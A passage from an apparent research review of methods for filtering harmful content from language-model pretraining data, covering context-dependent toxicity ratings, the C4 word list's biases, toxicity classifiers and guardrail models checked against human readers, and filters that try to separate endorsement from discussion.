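| | Toxic in context | Not toxic in context |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic when read alone** | 7 | 4 |
| **Not toxic when read alone** | 9 | 230 |

The comment "Great argument!" is hard to judge alone. It followed a comment that called someone "inherently stupid", and could be sincere or mocking.

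Some of the 13 changes may not be due to context, because two groups of people will disagree a little even when they see the same thing. Suppose all the comments were clear-cut and each person misjudged 5% of them. Two panels of three would then still disagree about 1.4% of the comments, or three or four in 250. The researchers did not have a second group judge the comments without context, so the number of changes to subtract is unknown. A larger sample supports the direction of the effect. Crowd workers labeled 10,000 comments alone and 10,000 others in context, and the share labeled toxic was 0.6% in the first set and 1.5% in the second.

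A follow-up by some of the same researchers found nearly the same rate of change, but in the opposite direction. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, took 10,000 online comments from a public collection in which about ten people had already rated each comment without context. Five new people then rated each comment with the previous comment in view. The yes-or-no toxicity label changed for 5.3% of the comments. The share of people who called a comment toxic fell for 24% of the comments and rose for 10%.

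Xenos and colleagues describe this result as consistent with the 2020 study, but the 2020 figures moved in the opposite direction. The two sets of comments came from different sources, and perhaps news readers write more comments that merely sound rude. The follow-up also compared different pools of annotators, recruited at different times, so differences between the annotators, not the context, may explain some of the fall. Some of the smaller changes were unavoidable, because if one person in ten calls a comment toxic, no group of five can produce the same share. The figure of about 5% is fairly consistent across the two studies, but it is still unclear whether context mostly raises or lowers perceived toxicity.

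### Classifiers that receive the context

In 2020, Pavlopoulos and colleagues built several toxicity classifiers that also read the previous comment, but found that this context did not consistently improve performance. The largest gains were for Perspective API and a classifier based on BERT, whose chances of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one rose from 79% and 78%, respectively, to 82%. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Because so few comments depended on context, the classifiers had few examples to learn from and the test was unlikely to detect an improvement.

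Xenos and colleagues then looked separately at the comments whose ratings had changed most. Giving Perspective API the previous comment reduced its errors on these comments, a benefit hidden in the average over all comments, but the errors remained large.

They also trained a model to predict how much context would change a comment's rating, using only the comment itself. They used it to pick 250 comments from two million, and these included clearly more context-dependent comments than 250 random ones did. This is encouraging for filters, because a model without access to the context may still be able to identify texts that should be judged in context. A developer could send those texts to a slower check instead of deleting them.

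*Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues, 2025) found that context helped one model but not another. The study tested how well models could predict which comments moderators had removed from the forum of *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper, using data in which half the comments had been removed. A small neural network that the researchers trained was right 66% of the time from the comment alone, and 70% when it also received the article's title. Adding the user's record of past removals raised accuracy to 73%, but the researchers also changed the network's design for that test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already outdated at the time, stayed at about 63% with or without the title.

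One likely reason for the difference is that the small networks had learned from tens of thousands of the newspaper's own decisions, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had only a prompt. The newspaper also removes comments for being off topic, and the title helps identify those, so the gain for the small networks may have little to do with harm. The user's record is a different kind of context, because it helps predict what a person will write but doesn't clarify what a comment means. A filter that relies on it will delete some harmless comments because their authors have misbehaved before.

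Some widely used filters receive no context. In their audit of Twitch, Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful messages through AutoMod, which blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless messages, and changing the order made no difference. This result fits a filter that judges each message separately. But the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, so a filter that considered the conversation might rightly have made the same decisions.

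AutoMod seems to rely heavily on slurs. The researchers took 110 hateful messages without slurs that it had let through and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Across two collections of implicit hate, including the tweets from *Latent Hatred*, it caught only 6.8% of the hateful messages.

### Replies on Bluesky

The most recent evidence comes from the social network Bluesky, which publishes its moderation decisions. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful in some way and judged each one in isolation. They agreed that 91% of the posts that started a thread were harmful, but only 72% of the replies. For many of the replies, they noted that they could not decide without seeing more of the conversation.

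Missing context explains only part of this gap, because replies and opening posts tend to receive different labels. Labelled opening posts are mostly sexual or graphic images, which are easy to recognise. Nearly all posts labelled "rude" are replies, and people disagree about rudeness anyway. Singh and colleagues agreed with only about half of the "rude" labels. For the labels "intolerant" and "threat", they agreed with Bluesky slightly more often on replies than on opening posts, though the sample had few opening posts with either label. To isolate the effect of context, they would have had to judge the same replies again with the thread in view.

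Bluesky's practice suggests which labels require closer judgment. Its automated system typically applied the pornography label within about six seconds of a post's appearance. Human moderators apply the "rude" label, and the median delay was 8.4 days. Much of that delay may be the wait for someone to report the post, but Bluesky evidently does not trust a machine to decide whether a post is rude.

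### What the rates imply for the error floor

The Wikipedia experiment puts an upper bound on the error floor. The people who saw only the comment were in effect a text-only filter, and if the labels given in context are correct, they misjudged 5.2% of the comments. The floor for comments like these should therefore be no higher than 5.2%, apart from sampling error. The larger sample lowers this bound to 1.5%, because only 1.5% of its comments were toxic in context and a filter that deleted nothing would have misjudged only those.

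The 5.2% rate is low mainly because harm is rare, as in the invented corpus. Of the 16 comments in the small sample that were toxic in context, the people without context missed nine, or 56%. Of the 11 that they called toxic, four were harmless in context. These figures matter more than the 5.2% to a developer who wants to remove toxic comments, but they are very uncertain. With only 16 toxic comments, the true share that people miss without context could easily be anywhere from a third to three-quarters.

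The experiments cannot establish the floor itself, because that would require the probability that a given text is harmful across all the settings in which it occurs, and each comment appeared in only one. The annotators also saw very little context. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed crowd workers more of the earlier discussion, the workers tended to ignore all of it, so the researchers showed only the title and one previous comment. Someone who knew the commenter or had followed the whole argument might have judged more of the comments differently.

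### From short posts to web pages

Developers mostly filter web pages, where the rate is probably lower because a whole page is more likely to supply its own context. The Wikipedia comments averaged between 100 and 161 characters, and all of them were replies. A forum page in a web archive, by contrast, often contains the whole thread, so a filter applied to the full page also covers the previous comment.

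Context may, however, matter more in web text than in discussions among encyclopedia editors. Editors discussing an article seldom have reason to quote a racist pamphlet, but historians, journalists and campaigners often do. Mendu and colleagues estimate that more web pages discuss harmful subjects than promote them. Pavlopoulos and colleagues themselves expect context to matter more in sarcastic exchanges and in conversations about groups that often suffer abuse.

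The 5% figure therefore doesn't apply to web pages, and it is hard to guess whether the right figure is higher or lower. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with whole pages, showing one group only the text and another group the text with its site, author and date.

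## Word lists and toxicity classifiers checked against human readers

The word list used to clean C4 deleted about one web page in thirteen. It catches a good deal of pornography, but fewer than a third of the deleted pages belonged to groups of mainly sexual material. In later studies, researchers ran the same list alongside toxicity classifiers and asked people which flagged sentences they would delete. The classifiers flagged much less text than the list, and often different text from one another. Two student readers would have kept nearly nine in ten of the flagged sentences, although the researchers had picked the sentences to include many hard cases.

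### How one listed word deleted a whole page

The word list used to filter C4 began as a way to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). Mistakes there do little harm, because someone who gets no suggestion can still type the word. In C4, a single listed word such as "sex" anywhere on a page caused the whole page to be deleted.

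C4 was built from 1.1 billion English pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019. Its filters removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences and pages with placeholder text, among other things. Without the word list, they would have left 395 million pages instead of 365 million.

The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. A rule that deletes every page containing a listed word is bound to remove long pages more often. If each word has a small probability *p* of being on the list, independently of the others, a page of *n* words survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one listed word in 10,000, the rule deletes 4% of pages with 400 words, 13% of those with 1,400 and 63% of those with 10,000. Listed words cluster in real text, so the actual figures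 differ, but long pages should still be deleted more often. This is unfortunate because long documents are the most likely to contain the context a reader needs to judge a word.

### What the deleted pages contained

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages and had a program sort them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the pages. Other groups were about science, medicine, health, law or politics.

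The other 69% were not necessarily wrongful deletions. The groups show what a page is about, and a page about politics can be full of slurs. Someone has to read the pages to count the wrongful deletions.

The researchers checked 22 kinds of identity term, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and found that words for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with deletion. They read a random sample of 50 deleted documents and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

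They also estimated the dialect of each page, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The list deleted 42% of the pages in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Part of this gap comes from the measurement itself, because the list includes a spelling of the n-word that some Black speakers have reclaimed, and that spelling probably also makes the model more likely to classify a page as African-American English. But a filter that treats a feature of a dialect as an obscenity will delete pages in that dialect more often, so the result still fairly describes what the list does.

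However, African-American English is scarce in C4 mainly for reasons other than the list. Only 0.07% of the final pages were in that dialect, and the 42% deletion rate implies that the share would have been about 0.11% without the list. Most of the shortage must come from the web itself, from the other cleaning steps, or from a dialect-detection model that was trained on tweets and may miss the dialect in more formal prose.

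Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web corpora with word lists. They expect models trained on the filtered text to work poorly on writing by and about minorities. That is plausible, but confirming it would require training models on both the filtered and unfiltered text, not just comparing the texts.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

In a survey that first appeared in 2025 and then at the AAAI conference in 2026, Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. Some developers use word lists, toxicity classifiers or lists of blocked sites, train only on trusted sources, or favour pages that resemble trusted text. Some follow links that Reddit users have upvoted, or apply their own safety policy, which they usually leave unspecified. Others use human curation. For example, the organisers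 of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, held hackathons where people chose websites to include. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that descriptions of filtering had become vaguer over time, as developers relied more on safety measures after pretraining.

They then tested seven filters on five samples from an August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. In each sample they found about 128,000 mentions of people with a Wikipedia page and looked up each person's gender and origin. "Postcolonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter would remove.

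| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
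| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The C4 list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men. Much of that gap comes from removing pornographic text, which the list's users want removed. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in the sentences that the harm filters flagged, but it was not among the top five for Western women in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad, but point out that it makes particular groups of women less visible.

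Other matches look like plain errors. The five listed words that matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Since every sentence in the test named a person, many of the matches for "dick" were probably the name Dick. The Hatebase list, which researchers had already refined to reduce false alarms, still contained "married to" and "of white", which were both among its five most frequent matches.

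The C4 word list had little effect on the overall balance of men and women. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, and the table's figures imply that they would account for 21.2% afterwards. The Reddit-based quality filter changes the balance about ten times as much, raising women's share to 24.7%. Someone worried about how few women appear in training data should probably look first at what the web contains and at the quality filters.

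Quality filters do not replace harm filters, though. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged (the paper gives both 90.5% and 93.5%). The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both were therefore more likely to keep flagged sentences than others. The flags contain errors, but those errors would have to be very odd to hide a strong tendency to remove harmful sentences.

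The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences. Perspective API flagged only 459, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of these. But profanity-check flagged only 36% of the 2,649 sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. A developer who switched from FastText to profanity-check would therefore keep most of the sentences that FastText would have deleted, even though both programs are meant to detect the same thing.

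This experiment covers people with Wikipedia articles, who are mostly Western men, and it scores the lists and toxicity classifiers on single sentences. C4's rule deletes any page that contains a listed word, so it removes many mentions that a sentence-by-sentence test would keep.

### Two readers and 500 sentences

Stranisci and colleagues added human readers in their 2026 audit. They took sentences containing words for gender or origin, or people's names, from 102,727 documents in the same August 2024 crawl. They ran four filters on these sentences: the C4 list, the Hatebase list, the FastText classifier behind an open corpus called Dolma, and HateBERT, a language model with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also ran Meta's Llama Guard 3, the academic MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, three guardrail models of similar size.

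Two undergraduate linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. For each one, they said whether they would remove the document and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. These questions suit a training-data filter better than asking whether the sentence is toxic, because the reader has to consider both wrongly keeping a document and wrongly removing it.

The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters flagged and 91.3% of the content that guardrails flagged. They most often wanted to keep a sentence because it gave practical information, as 76 sentences did. One of these described how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin, and Dolma's classifier was the only filter that had flagged it. They wanted to keep another 54 sentences for expressing political views. They marked 41 sentences for removal because they sexualised sex workers and 35 because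 they invited risky behaviour, such as buying cannabis sweets.

Some of the students' reasons for keeping text are debatable. One student argued for keeping a sentence that advertised call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. Many developers would delete that advertisement. If they are right to, the error rates of 88.5% and 91.3% are overestimates.

The sample also makes the systems look worse than they are. The researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. At least one system must be wrong about each such sentence, so the figures don't represent error rates on the web. The students also judged sentences without seeing the documents they came from, although the question was whether to remove the document. A sentence may be more or less harmful than the page it comes from.

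The two students' agreement was moderate. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. If they chose removal about equally often, these figures imply that each chose it for roughly one sentence in six, and that they agreed to remove only about 45 sentences and disagreed on about 75. Two readers are enough to show that people often reject a filter's decision, but not to establish which decisions are right, and Stranisci and colleagues treat the exercise as a first pass.

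### Harm that passed every filter

The same audit looked for missed harm among 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. MD-Judge classified 2,948 of these (1.1%) under toxicity and harmful representation, the kind of harm most of the filters are supposed to catch.

The guardrails' verdicts can't be taken as the truth either. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. If the same rate applied to the 2,948 sentences, only about 260 would be harmful sentences that were missed, or one in a thousand of the unflagged sentences. That estimate is very rough, but it shows that the amount of missed harm depends heavily on whether one believes the guardrails or the students. The guardrails were also doing an unfamiliar task, because they received isolated sentences from web pages as if a user had typed them.

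The other guardrails mostly flagged content that the filters do not screen for. Among sentences the filters had not flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard most often flagged non-violent illegal acts and politically sensitive topics. Counting these as failures of a list of sexual words would be unfair.

The C4 list agreed surprisingly well with the guardrails, with a kappa of 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard, a modern language model, had kappas of only 0.34 and 0.30 with the same two. Stranisci and colleagues take this as a sign that guardrails react to individual words, as a list does. It may also mean that the list is a decent detector of sexual content, which the guardrails rightly flag as unsafe for many uses. Both explanations could be true, and agreement scores alone can't distinguish between them.

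### Flag rates by group

In the audit, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, and all three guardrails showed gaps in the same direction. The list also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

According to the paper, these rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, not ordinary text. This can create a gap between two groups that a filter treats identically. For example, a list might flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about each group. If other filters flag 10 more sentences about the first group and 3 more about the second, the list accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 77% of those about the second, entirely because of the other filters.

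The published numbers do not quite fit that description, either. If every sentence in the set had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. The flagged and unflagged sets together also contain 21,561 more sentences than the paper's reported total of 308,308. Perhaps some sentences are in both sets and have no flag at all. Until the researchers clear this up, the group rates are weak evidence that filters treat one group worse than another. The earlier studies are better evidence because they compared what each filter removed with all the text it received.

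The rates for Central America call for caution. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning the region, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, whereas the Hatebase list flagged 0.2% and HateBERT 0.4%. Llama Guard flagged 26.2% of the sentences about all other regions. A few pornographic or advertising pages that repeat a nationality hundreds of times could easily produce such uniform results, but ordinary writing about Guatemala or Honduras would be unlikely to, even among sentences that some filter had flagged.

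The sample must contain at least 400 or so sentences, because in a smaller one a single sentence would make up more than 0.2%. But 400 sentences from three pages are much weaker evidence than 400 from different pages. The researchers calculated the confidence intervals for these rates as if every sentence were independent, although they did allow for sentences from the same document when they calculated agreement between systems. They do not break the Central American figure down by page, so it is unclear whether a handful of pages produced it. Anyone with the data could settle this by counting the pages.

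### What developers do now

Researchers still use C4's word list, but increasingly as a search tool. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, used it to search parts of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a similar search of the training data for Apertus, an open multilingual model. A crude list works better for searching than for deleting, because a person can look at each match before acting on it. Even phrases that sound unambiguous need this review. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included pages asserting the claim, pages refuting it and a report of a court rejecting it.

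Developers also write new word lists when they care far more about missing harmful text than about deleting harmless text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list written to remove text about AI systems turning against people. It was meant to catch all 230 examples in a hand-labelled set while deleting less than 10% of the training data. Terms such as "neural networks" triggered many of the deletions, and much of the deleted text was about science, software or the military. Deleting this extra text is sensible in an experiment on what a model learns when a subject is absent.

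Apertus relied on toxicity classifiers. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, trained them on texts rated for four kinds of bias and for violence and abuse. Because toxic examples were scarce, they counted any text with a rating above zero as toxic, then balanced the training set so that half the examples were toxic. Balancing inflates the scores but does not affect the 5% cut, which depends only on their order.

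The filter also covered less of the data than one might assume from the 5% figure. It worked in only nine of the 1,811 languages in the training data. The developers exempted code, mathematics and two educational collections, including FineWeb-Edu, because they considered these already strictly selected. FineWeb-Edu supplied the English web text for the first training stage, which was a third of the larger model's training. Stranisci and Hardmeier's results give some reason to doubt that selecting for quality removes toxic text, but they tested similarity to Wikipedia and Reddit links, and a classifier for educational value may do better.

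Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering harmful content and personal information out of the pretraining data for Beam, an open-weight model from November 2026. Quality filters removed far more text. After deduplication, simple rules removed 68% of the general English web text, and a quality classifier removed 55% of the rest. Together they removed about 86%, many times the share that any harm filter removed in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test.

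Reflection found that standard quality rules can also make bad mistakes when applied to every page alike. They would have deleted 80 to 88% of the technical web text that the company ended up keeping, about 1.8 trillion tokens. The company therefore sorted pages into mathematics, code, other science and general text, and wrote separate rules for each. To test its quality classifier, it hand-picked documents likely to mislead it, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu ranked a good document above a bad one only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, while Reflection's own did so 91% of the time. The test is small and Reflection designed it, but it suggests that a quality classifier can easily rate good writing as bad because its subject is unpleasant.

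### The case for crude filters

Crude filters are cheap to run. A word list needs no labelled examples and no model, and checking a page against it takes almost no computing power. According to Dodge and colleagues, running all of C4's cleaning scripts on over a billion pages costs thousands of dollars. The long GPT-4 Omni prompt that Mendu and colleagues tested would require a separate call to a large model for each of those pages.

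A word list is also easy to inspect, because anyone can read it, rerun it and find out which word caused a given page to be removed. Researchers know so much about the failures of the C4 list because its makers published it and others could rebuild the corpus without it. Outsiders can't check a filter this way if its code and deleted text are secret, so it would be wrong to assume that secret filters make fewer mistakes.

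The list probably removes much of the sexually explicit material on the web. If the sample of deleted pages was representative, about 9 million of the 30 million pages it deleted from C4 were in the largely sexual groups. Those 9 million were 2.4% of the pages the list was applied to. Earlier research cited by Altemir Marinas and colleagues estimated that about 2% of pages in Common Crawl were explicit. The two figures are based on different collections and definitions, so they cannot show what fraction of explicit pages the list caught, but they are consistent with a high one.

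A word list is defensible for a developer who mainly wants to exclude pornography, but the case for using one against hate speech is much weaker. Much hateful text contains no slur, and the Hatebase list agreed only weakly with every guardrail and flagged sentences about who was married to whom. Excluding hate speech requires a method that considers more than individual words.

Even for pornography, a small change might prevent many of the errors. A developer could delete a page only when listed words make up more than a certain share of its text. This would keep a long medical report that mentions sex twice while still removing a page of pornographic advertisements. It might also remove a sex education page, which can use the same words about as often as pornography does.

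## Filters that try to tell endorsement from discussion

A filter needs some way to detect the writer's attitude if it is to delete a page that preaches racial hatred but keep a news report about people who preach it. One team tried this in 2021 by measuring whether a hateful sentence would fit on the page, but about nine in ten of the pages their filter selected were not harmful. A classifier from 2025 does well on pornography but poorly on hate, mostly because it fails to distinguish reporting a hateful act from promoting one.

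### Scoring a page by what could follow it

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model's predictions to filter training data. They wrote short statements of views they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race," and measured how likely the model was to continue a page with each one. That statement would be very unlikely after a recipe but quite likely after a post on a white supremacist's blog.

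A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a page *d* and a statement *t* made up of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the probability of the whole statement is the product

p(*t* | *d*) = p(*t*₁ | *d*) × p(*t*₂ | *d*, *t*₁) × … × p(*t*ₙ | *d*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

The researchers scored each statement by the logarithm of this probability, so more likely statements scored closer to zero. They deleted a page if any statement scored above −4.0. A score of −4.0 corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%, which is implausibly high for an entire sentence, so the score is presumably an average per token.

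The team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter scoring model on 366 gigabytes of web text that included C4. To save memory, they limited the page excerpt and the statement together to 384 tokens, or roughly 300 words, so the filter scored every page by its opening. Models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find pages related to the statements, so the method needs a fairly capable model.

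However, a sentence can fit on a page whose author rejects it. An article that quotes white supremacists to rebut them may well follow one quotation with another. Another of the statements, "Antifa is anti-American," would fit after much ordinary political writing.

### How much harm the 2021 filter caught

Eleven of the team's colleagues labelled a sample of pages. They labelled a page "harmful" if it contained hate speech, propaganda or misinformation, "expository" if it discussed a sensitive subject without promoting harmful views, and "counterspeech" if it argued against such views. They labelled the other pages "non-harmful", or "unknown" if the text was unreadable or not in English.

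| | Harmful | Counterspeech or exposition | Non-harmful | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed for deletion | 9.43% | 5.86% | 83.16% | 1.55% |
| Proposed for keeping | 0.66% | 0.80% | 92.66% | 5.88% |

These percentages don't show how much of the harmful text the filter caught, because that also depends on the size of the deleted group. Ngo and colleagues describe pages in the top 10% of scores as likelier to be harmful, but the cut-off of −4.0 shrank the dataset by only 3.7%. The paper leaves it unclear which of these groups the labelled sample represents. For 10,000 pages, the two possibilities give:

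| Size of deleted group | Harmful pages deleted | Harmful pages kept | Share of harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 of 1,000 | 59 of 9,000 | 61% |
| 3.7% | 35 of 370 | 64 of 9,630 | 35% |

The sample may also represent the whole top 10%, even though the final filter deleted only the highest-scoring part of it. The filter would then have caught less than 61% of the harmful pages, and about 23% if those pages were spread evenly through the top 10%.

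The filter detects a page's subject better than its stance. Harmful pages were 14 times as common in the deleted group as in the kept group, but counterspeech and exposition were also seven times as common. Among pages in these classes, 62% of the deleted ones were harmful, compared with 45% of the kept ones. A filter that could not detect stance would have produced equal percentages, so this filter had a limited ability to detect it.

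Most of the wrongful deletions had nothing to do with hate. The published examples include a news site's rules against hateful material in reader comments and a report of Donald Trump complaining about German cars. By Elkan's cost rule, deleting a group in which 9.43% of pages are harmful is worthwhile only if a missed harm is more than 9.6 times as bad as a wrongful deletion. A developer with plenty of text might accept that, since losing a few percent of ordinary web pages does little harm. Losing counterspeech is more serious because there is so little of it. If the deleted group was the top 10%, the filter removed 45% of all counterspeech and exposition.

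### What the filtering did to the models

The researchers trained models with 355 million parameters on different versions of the data, then used Perspective API to score 5,000 texts from each model. Maximum toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 for the model trained on unfiltered text and 0.88 for the one trained on text filtered with a word list. It was 0.78 for the model trained on text filtered with the word list and then the new filter. Perspective API would not have flagged most of the pages that the new filter removed, so the improvement isn't simply a result of filtering and testing with similar tools.

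When each of the four statements was tried separately, two gave 0.75 and 0.77, slightly better than all four together, even though the combined filter removed more text. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore probably noise, but the drop from 0.88 to 0.78 looks real.

The effect on general ability is harder to interpret. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model was right 68.0% of the time and the word-list model 62.2%. Adding the new filter raised accuracy to 67.5%. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the new filter leaves better text. But it ran on the text that remained after the word list was applied, so it is surprising that deleting a few percent more would raise accuracy by five points. Variation between training runs may explain part of the gain.

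The team suspected that models trained on filtered text score lower because the tests contain offensive text. They checked this with smaller models by removing test items that contained blocked words. The model trained on unfiltered text still did better, so this doesn't seem to explain the difference.

### Safe, topical and toxic pages

Mendu and colleagues had a much stronger language model judge each page against written definitions. They distinguished topical from toxic pages for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, "ideological" harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. A page unrelated to a harm counts as safe.

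GPT-4 Omni, a 2024 model from OpenAI, labelled pages using a prompt with instructions and worked examples for drawing these distinctions. Measured against the two experts' labels, it had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages of any kind, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective API. The experts agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The written definitions worked better with some models than with others. The same prompt had a recall of 0.55 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 0.03 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The researchers had tuned the wording to GPT-4 Omni, so a developer who switches models would have to retest the prompt.

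To avoid running GPT-4 Omni on every page, the team trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to imitate it. They used the prompt to label three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and kept 253,000 for training, discarding most of the safe pages to balance the classes. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and makes a separate three-way decision for each kind of harm. The table gives F1 scores for identifying toxic pages.

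| Kind of harm | Toxic pages in the expert set | Prompt compared with experts | HarmFormer compared with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological | 50 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual | 41 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted | 12 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Any kind | – | 0.83 | 0.85 |

HarmFormer's scores measure how well it reproduces the prompt's labels, including the mistaken ones. Its score of 0.88 on self-inflicted harm is less impressive than it looks because experts agreed with only 59% of the prompt's toxic labels in that category, though the expert set had very few such pages. On a separate public set of short texts labelled by people, HarmFormer's precision was 0.64 and its recall was 0.84.

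The overall score of 0.85 also does not show how poorly HarmFormer did on hate and violence, its weakest category. It missed 56% of the pages labeled toxic for hate or violence using the prompt, and 41% of the pages it flagged for that reason were false alarms. A filter can do this badly on hate and violence and still remove most toxic pages, because more than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual and only about one in twenty is hateful or violent.

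Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that merely report hate or violence, the same kind of page that caused errors with the prompt. In C4, about 2.8% of pages are topical for hate and violence, and 0.3% are toxic. If HarmFormer misclassified one in twenty topical pages as toxic, it would wrongly delete about 0.14% of all pages, compared with the roughly 0.13% it would delete correctly.

Mendu and colleagues did not train a language model on text filtered by HarmFormer, though they plan to. It is not yet known whether keeping the topical pages makes a model safer or more capable than deleting everything on the subject would.

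### Reading more of the page

A longer excerpt can include the sentence in which a writer condemns the views quoted earlier. Mendu and colleagues tested how much this helps by training the same kind of classifier on excerpts of 512 and 1,024 tokens. Doubling the length raised precision slightly, from 0.86 to 0.88, and recall from 0.79 to 0.81. Even the longer excerpt covers only about 800 words, so the classifier does not receive the end of a long article.

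Many of the remaining errors come from misreading the text rather than from missing text. A classifier that mistakes a full news report for hate speech has usually failed to use information in the report. Current models are much better at interpreting text than GPT-4 Omni, and would probably make fewer of these mistakes given the same page.

### Training a classifier to state the intent

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tried to improve how models interpret prompts by training them to state the user's intent before judging whether a prompt is harmful. They used annotations of 1,275 prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier to label as safe or harmful. For each prompt, annotators wrote a sentence describing what the user was trying to achieve, then said whether the prompt was harmful.

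An 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially averaged an F1 of 0.749 across five test sets. Training it to imitate the annotators raised this to 0.792. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts gave 0.818. When the model also had to match the annotators' descriptions of intent, as judged by another language model, the score rose to 0.836. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without special training.

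The comparison between 0.818 and 0.836 is the fairest test of the idea, because both models had to write an intent and only one was rewarded for getting it right. The gain is small, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly. In several cases, the model trained by imitation wrote almost the same intent as the better model but still labeled a harmless prompt harmful, apparently because of an alarming word, so those errors had little to do with misreading the user.

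About 30% of the imitation-trained model's errors remained under all three more advanced training methods. Many of these errors involved requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. The annotators agreed only moderately on which prompts were harmful, with a kappa of 0.55, though the researchers had deliberately picked hard cases.

The annotators saw only the prompt, so they had to guess carefully at the user's intent. A locksmith and a burglar can send the same question about a lock, and an annotator would have to give both the same intent. Training on such guesses therefore can't lower the minimum error rate. Intent may be even harder to infer from web pages, because the request in a prompt often reveals the user's goal, while a web page may give no hint of its author's.

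### One text judged by several criteria

Mendu and colleagues count a page as toxic if it either promotes a harm or gives instructions for one. A page can do one without the other, as with a neutrally worded manual for something dangerous or a furious rant with no usable instructions. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether language models can distinguish such properties. They asked four models to judge the same texts by the harshness of the wording, the author's intention and whether the text contained usable instructions.

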